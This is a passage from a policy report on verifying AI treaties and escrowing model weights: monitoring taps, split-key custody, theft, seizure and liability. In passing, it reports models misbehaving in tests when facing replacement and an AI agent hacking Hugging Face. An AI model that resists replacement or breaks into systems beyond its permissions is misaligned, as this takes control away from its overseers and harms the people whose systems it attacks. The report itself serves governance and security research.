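Inspectors could also have the operator periodically wipe the computers' memory to remove anything left by undeclared work. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports Amodo's estimates that a wipe would take about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, mostly because disks are slow, or about 43 minutes for part of one, excluding the disks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists wiping memory every few minutes among measures that could substantially slow secret training. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds on that list.

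According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, Amodo has identified 17 engineering projects that the approach needs, and most either haven't started or aren't on track.

### Training, guards and hidden computers

Training is harder to check than ordinary use because it involves much more traffic inside the data centre and its software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer predictable alternatives because these make training more stable. He would begin by checking answers and rely on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Training spread across several data centres would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to monitor very fast connections between them.

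One commenter worried that exact repetition would force operators to freeze all their software, since any update could change the results. If that made monitored computers slow and expensive, companies would prefer unmonitored ones. Cankaya replied that popular software already gives repeatable answers under the same conditions, and the commenter accepted this for answering questions but not for training. Operators would still have to record every software version and keep old ones available for as long as Belmar could request a check.

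Storage could be expensive too. Cankaya's estimate of 600 gigabits a second for a data centre with 200,000 chips comes to about 6.5 petabytes a day. Most of that is repetitive formatting around each token, so it should compress well. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the cost estimate for the taps doesn't include storage, guards or the isolated room.

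The tap is useful only if data can't leave by another route, so guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch who enters, trace the cables and detect unexpected signals. The isolated room would need stricter protection, because it contains Belmar's computers and Arden's weights, and leaking even a few bits could matter. It might hold only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than the rest of the building. But each monitored data centre would need a room like this, unless Arden agreed to send its secrets to a shared one.

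This system covers only the data centres that Belmar knows about, a limit it shares with the declared inventories in other treaty proposals. Cankaya leaves the search for hidden data centres to other methods, such as tracking chips. When a commenter raised the problem, he agreed that it was very important and said the solutions were probably more political than technical.

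## Who would hold the weights under escrow

Cankaya's inspectors can rerun a question only if the operator still has the weights that produced the original answer. A registered 32-byte hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the model from it.

Suppose Larkfield had deleted the weights behind entry 4188, its fine-tuned version of Heron, when it withdrew that version in September. In November the police would know which model to ask about, but they couldn't test whether it would have written the attacker's malware. If a customer accused an auditor of missing a fault in a deleted model, the auditor couldn't repeat the audit either.

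Escrow would preserve the evidence by having the developer deposit the weights, or the keys to them, with a third party that may release or use them only under agreed conditions. US voting machine makers already deposit certified software in this way. Nobody seems to have published a complete plan for escrowing audited AI models, but contracts, bills and proposals written for other purposes cover parts of what it would need.

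The deposit would have to include the served system's filters, system prompt and software as well as its weights, because retesting the system requires all of them. If the registry holds a randomised commitment, the deposit would also have to include the random string.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can run them | How the preserved copy could be lost | Who could leak them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
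| The developer keeps a sealed copy and the regulator holds the commitment | The developer | The developer | The developer deletes it or goes out of business | The developer |
| A government agency holds a copy | The developer and the agency | Both, if the agency has enough chips | The agency loses or destroys it | The developer or the agency |
| A commercial or non-profit agent holds a copy | The developer, and the agent if it has the key | The developer, and whoever receives a released copy | The agent fails or ends the contract | The developer or the agent |
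| The computing provider checks the weights against a registered hash | The developer, and the provider unless the hardware prevents it | The developer, on the provider's machines | The developer deletes it, because the provider preserves nothing | The developer or the provider |
| Five parties share the key to an encrypted copy, and any three can open it | The developer, or three key holders together | The same, if the key holders have enough chips | Three key holders lose their shares, or every encrypted copy disappears | The developer, or three key holders together |

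### The developer keeps the copy

If the developer keeps the weights, there is no new place to steal them from. The commitment stops the developer from handing over a different model when a dispute begins.

Anthropic already keeps old weights voluntarily. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve every model it releases or uses significantly internally for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a small, low-cost step. Keeping old models available to customers costs much more, because that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

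Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve model weights had little to do with audits. Some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users valued particular models, and researchers wanted to study old ones. Anthropic also thought that models might have preferences that matter morally. The promise doesn't give investigators any right to the weights, and it doesn't cover the filters and prompts used with them.

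A regulator could check that a sealed copy still exists while leaving it with the developer. If the registered value is the root of a hash tree, an inspector could visit once a year and check a random sample of the file's pieces against it. But the developer could delete the file the day after the visit. A company facing a ruinous lawsuit might want to, and a fine for deletion wouldn't deter a company that was already bankrupt.

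### A government agency holds a copy

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy demand the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested to carry it out, which could also include code and training data. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill hadn't become law by February 2026.

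The Energy Department is a plausible custodian because its laboratories run large supercomputers and guard nuclear weapons secrets. It could retest an old model without the developer's help, even if the developer had gone out of business.

The bill would give the department power to collect weights, but it leaves out the rules that would make this escrow. It doesn't specify where the department must store the weights, who may use them, or when it must return or destroy them. It also doesn't require a hash, so the department could hold a different snapshot from the one customers use. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill makes no provision for any weights the department still had by then.

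The bill also asks the department to propose ways of controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A developer that had to send its weights to the same department might reasonably wonder whether it would regain sole control of them.

### An escrow company or a non-profit holds a copy

Escrow companies have held software for customers since the 1980s (Ryan and Sweet, *Software Escrow*, 2024). A vendor deposits its source code, and the escrow company releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Some escrow companies now accept AI models. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes a deposit that includes the weights, training settings, a description of the training data, and a list of the chips and software needed to run the model.

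For a product built on another company's model, Escode's list includes the keys to that company's API. These keys may keep the product working after its vendor fails, but they don't preserve the underlying model. If OpenAI or DeepSeek withdrew that model, the keys would be no use to an auditor.

Ryan and Sweet, who work for an escrow company, consider both the code and the underlying data crucial to an AI deposit. A customer who needs to retrain the model would want both, but an auditor repeating a test does not need the training data. Leaving it out would make the deposit smaller and avoid storing personal information.

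The Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) considered a software contract for the state's video gambling in June 2018, and its papers include an unsigned escrow form from the storage company Iron Mountain. Under the form, the vendor can't remove or replace a deposit without the customer's written agreement. If the customer were a regulator, the same term would stop a developer from quietly swapping the weights.

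Other terms would need to change:

- Iron Mountain only inspects a deposit visually unless somebody pays for a test. In one of the more thorough tests, it compiles the deposited source code and compares the result with the program the customer is using. With weights, the agent could skip the compiling, hash the files and compare the result with the registry's reference value. It should also run a few of the audit's questions to make sure the model works.
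- The vendor must deposit the keys to any encrypted material, so the agent could read the weights.
- After the first year, Iron Mountain can end the contract with 60 days' notice. If the vendor and customer don't send joint instructions, it returns any disks to the vendor and erases electronic deposits. A regulator that expects to need the evidence for ten years couldn't accept this.

There seems to be no detailed proposal for a non-profit to hold frontier weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) comes closest, but it proposes a public trust to hold training data. The trust would collect data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue.

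Chan and colleagues worry that companies might lobby or corrupt the trust's board, and that a government might pressure the trust, for example to supply data for an intelligence agency's model. They suggest strict conflict-of-interest rules, outside oversight, independence like a central bank's, and funding the trust partly from its own licence income. A non-profit that held weights would face the same pressures and need similar protection, though fees from all registered developers would probably replace the licence income.

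### The computing provider checks a hash

Chan and colleagues also needed a way to confirm that a developer was deploying the model it had trained on the trust's data, not a version trained further on data from elsewhere. They propose that the trust check the training, then send a hash of the final weights to the computing provider. When the developer sets up its service, the provider hashes the weights and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the provider refuses to run the model and tells the trust, which starts regulatory action.

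Relying on a company that already hosts the model's weights avoids making an extra copy. But this arrangement doesn't preserve the weights for later tests, and it requires a provider independent of the developer. It therefore fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, as Google does.

For that case, Chan and colleagues suggest a check that does require a copy of the weights. The trust could send secret, unusual questions to both its own copy and the public service, then compare the probabilities that each gave to possible next words. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to these probabilities to make their models harder to copy, so they would have to explain these methods to the trust. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust can do little to verify which model a developer deploys if only the developer has the final weights.

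Newer hardware could keep the provider from reading the weights. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the key only after the provider's machine proves that it is running approved software on approved hardware. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the system must refuse to release the key whenever the machine's evidence doesn't match the reference values. The developer writes the key-release policy, which protects the developer from a dishonest provider. A regulator would also have to approve the policy to protect the public from a dishonest developer.

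### Splitting the key among five holders

With a split key, nobody has to trust a single custodian. Larkfield encrypts the deposit with a random key, and a machine splits the key into five shares, any three of which can recover the key. Larkfield, its regulator, an auditor, an escrow company and a university might each hold one share.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. A toy version uses whole numbers from 0 to 16 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. If the key is 13, the machine picks two more numbers at random, say 6 and 3, and forms

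f(x) = 13 + 6x + 3x² (mod 17)

It gives the five holders f(1) to f(5), which are 5, 3, 7, 0 and 16, and then erases the key and the formula. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is

3 × 5 − 3 × 3 + 7 = 13

Together, the first two holders know only that the key is 6 plus the third holder's number. That number could be anything from 0 to 16, so every key remains equally likely. The scheme works the same way for a real 256-bit key, but with a prime much larger than 17.

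| What happens | Can the honest holders open the copy? | Can anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield goes bankrupt and its share disappears | Yes, any three of the other four | No |
| Two holders lose their shares | Yes, if the remaining three all agree | No |
| Three holders lose their shares | No | No |
| A thief steals the encrypted file and copies two shares | Yes | No |
| The regulator and the auditor conspire | Yes, the other three | No |
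| Three holders conspire, or one government compels three | Not without one of those three | Yes |
| Larkfield persuades two other holders to refuse | No, unless a court compels one of them | No |

The split therefore survives any two lost shares or any two dishonest holders, but not every combination of lost shares and dishonest holders. If the university loses its share, Larkfield needs only one other holder to join it in refusing, which leaves two willing holders, too few to open the copy. The remaining holders should replace a lost share promptly. To prevent one government from forcing the copy open, no country should have more than two holders.

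Larkfield could still cheat at the start by encrypting a file of random numbers instead of the weights. To prevent this, the other holders would have to watch a trusted computer check the weights against the registered commitment before encrypting them. Opening the copy is also risky, because whoever controls the computer that combines the shares could keep the key. The holders could combine the shares in an isolated room like Cankaya's, or have a TEE combine them only after it proves that it is running the agreed test.

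*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses splitting a model's parameters or keys for international control, so that all parties must agree before anyone can use the model. This prevents unauthorised use better than requiring only three of five parties to agree, but losing a single part would make the model unusable.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project to build AI with human-level general abilities, in which the United States would have 52% of the votes. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them to the founding countries, whose leaders would all have access to off switches in the data centres. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text, though its author isn't confident in every suggestion. Because the weights would belong to the shared project,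 holding them is a different task from preserving evidence about a rival's model, and Arden and Belmar would still have to negotiate who could open a copy of Kestrel.

### Theft and seizure

The main objection to escrow is that every extra copy gives thieves another target. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Its researchers identified about 40 ways to attack model weights, according to VentureBeat. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists poorly monitored extra copies among the weaknesses attackers could exploit.

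The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief might leave no trace and a victim might not disclose the theft. The report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and an escrow company would probably find it even harder. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked in July 2026, is a platform where people share models.

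Splitting the key greatly reduces the theft risk that escrow adds. Suppose each custodian has a 1% chance of a serious theft each year. A second readable copy would nearly double the chance that someone steals the model. If thieves instead had to steal three of five key shares, and the thefts were independent, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 100,000, and they would still need the encrypted file. Real thefts wouldn't be fully independent, because one flaw in software that all five holders used could expose every share. The developer's working copy would remain as easy to steal as before.

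An archive can also accept restrictions that a busy commercial service can't. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings designed to protect models from the most advanced state attackers. Their few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access limit their general use, but this matters much less in a building that tests an old model a few times a year.

The hardware may improve as well. More than 20 experts and leaders ranked possible security projects by importance for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026). They placed protected hardware such as TEEs fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Both still need development, so a regulator can't yet rely on such a module. Scher and Thiergart warn that protecting weights against the strongest states could take many years.

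Seizure is harder to prevent with engineering. If Iron Mountain receives a court order for a deposit, its form agreement requires it to tell the vendor and customer unless the law forbids this, but it may then comply, so the vendor or customer has to fight the order. A developer's own government could probably seize the weights from the developer anyway, so escrow at home adds little risk. But a copy abroad gives a foreign government its own chance to seize them. Spreading key shares across countries helps, as long as no country can compel three holders.

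Escrow can also conflict with a promise to destroy a model. Belmar would presumably want no copy of the failed version of Kestrel to survive, but investigators might want one later to find out how dangerous it was. For a model like that, it may be better to keep the test records and delete the weights.

### Release, liability and bankruptcy

Commercial escrow exists to keep a customer's business running, so release means giving the customer the software. Escode lists insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach of contract, a change of ownership and a failure to update the deposit as common triggers for release. None of these covers a dispute about an audit. A regulator would want access after a serious incident, when somebody challenges a test result, or when the developer can't produce the registered weights.

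It also rarely needs to receive the weights. The custodians could run an agreed test, release only the results, and lock the copy again. A separate contract should cover a bank that wants to keep using Heron after Larkfield fails. Otherwise a copy that Larkfield deposited as evidence might end up in commercial use.

Under the Iron Mountain form, the agent has five business days to tell the vendor about a release request, and the vendor then has 20 business days to object. The process can take five weeks even if nobody objects. If the vendor does object, the deposit stays locked until the two sides agree, the vendor withdraws its objection, or an arbitrator or court decides. Such a delay may be acceptable in a dispute over an old audit, but not while an attack is under way. An AI escrow agreement could let a judge approve an urgent test within a day or two and hear the developer's objections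 before anyone publishes the results.

The standard liability terms are even less suitable. The form limits liability to one year's fees, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The basic fees are $2,000 a year, while a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The agent also carries $1 million of professional liability insurance, which would cover only a tiny part of the loss. People harmed by someone using a stolen model couldn't rely on the contract, because it gives no rights to outsiders.

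A higher liability limit would give the escrow agent a stronger reason to protect the weights, but few insurers would cover the full value of a frontier model. A government could cover losses above some amount, as many governments do for nuclear accidents, and set security standards in return. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes no compensation for a developer whose weights leaked from the Energy Department.

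If the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell the weights, which may be among its most valuable assets. The Iron Mountain form relies on section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which can let a customer keep using licensed technology after the licensor goes bankrupt. A regulator with no licence to the model might not get that protection, so a law should state that the regulator's testing rights survive bankruptcy and bind whoever buys the weights.

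Anthropic's promise to preserve its models lasts only as long as the company. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over preserving the weights until they are safe to release. A successor would need both permission and money. Under the Iron Mountain form, the escrow agent can end the contract if its fees remain unpaid 30 days after a warning, and a bankrupt developer is likely to miss a payment.

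Escode says customers usually pay the annual fees so that the protection continues if the vendor runs into trouble. For audited models, the regulator could pay, or the developer could pay in advance when it registers a snapshot. Ten years at the Iron Mountain form's basic rates would cost $20,000, but a custodian able to keep out a foreign intelligence service would charge far more.
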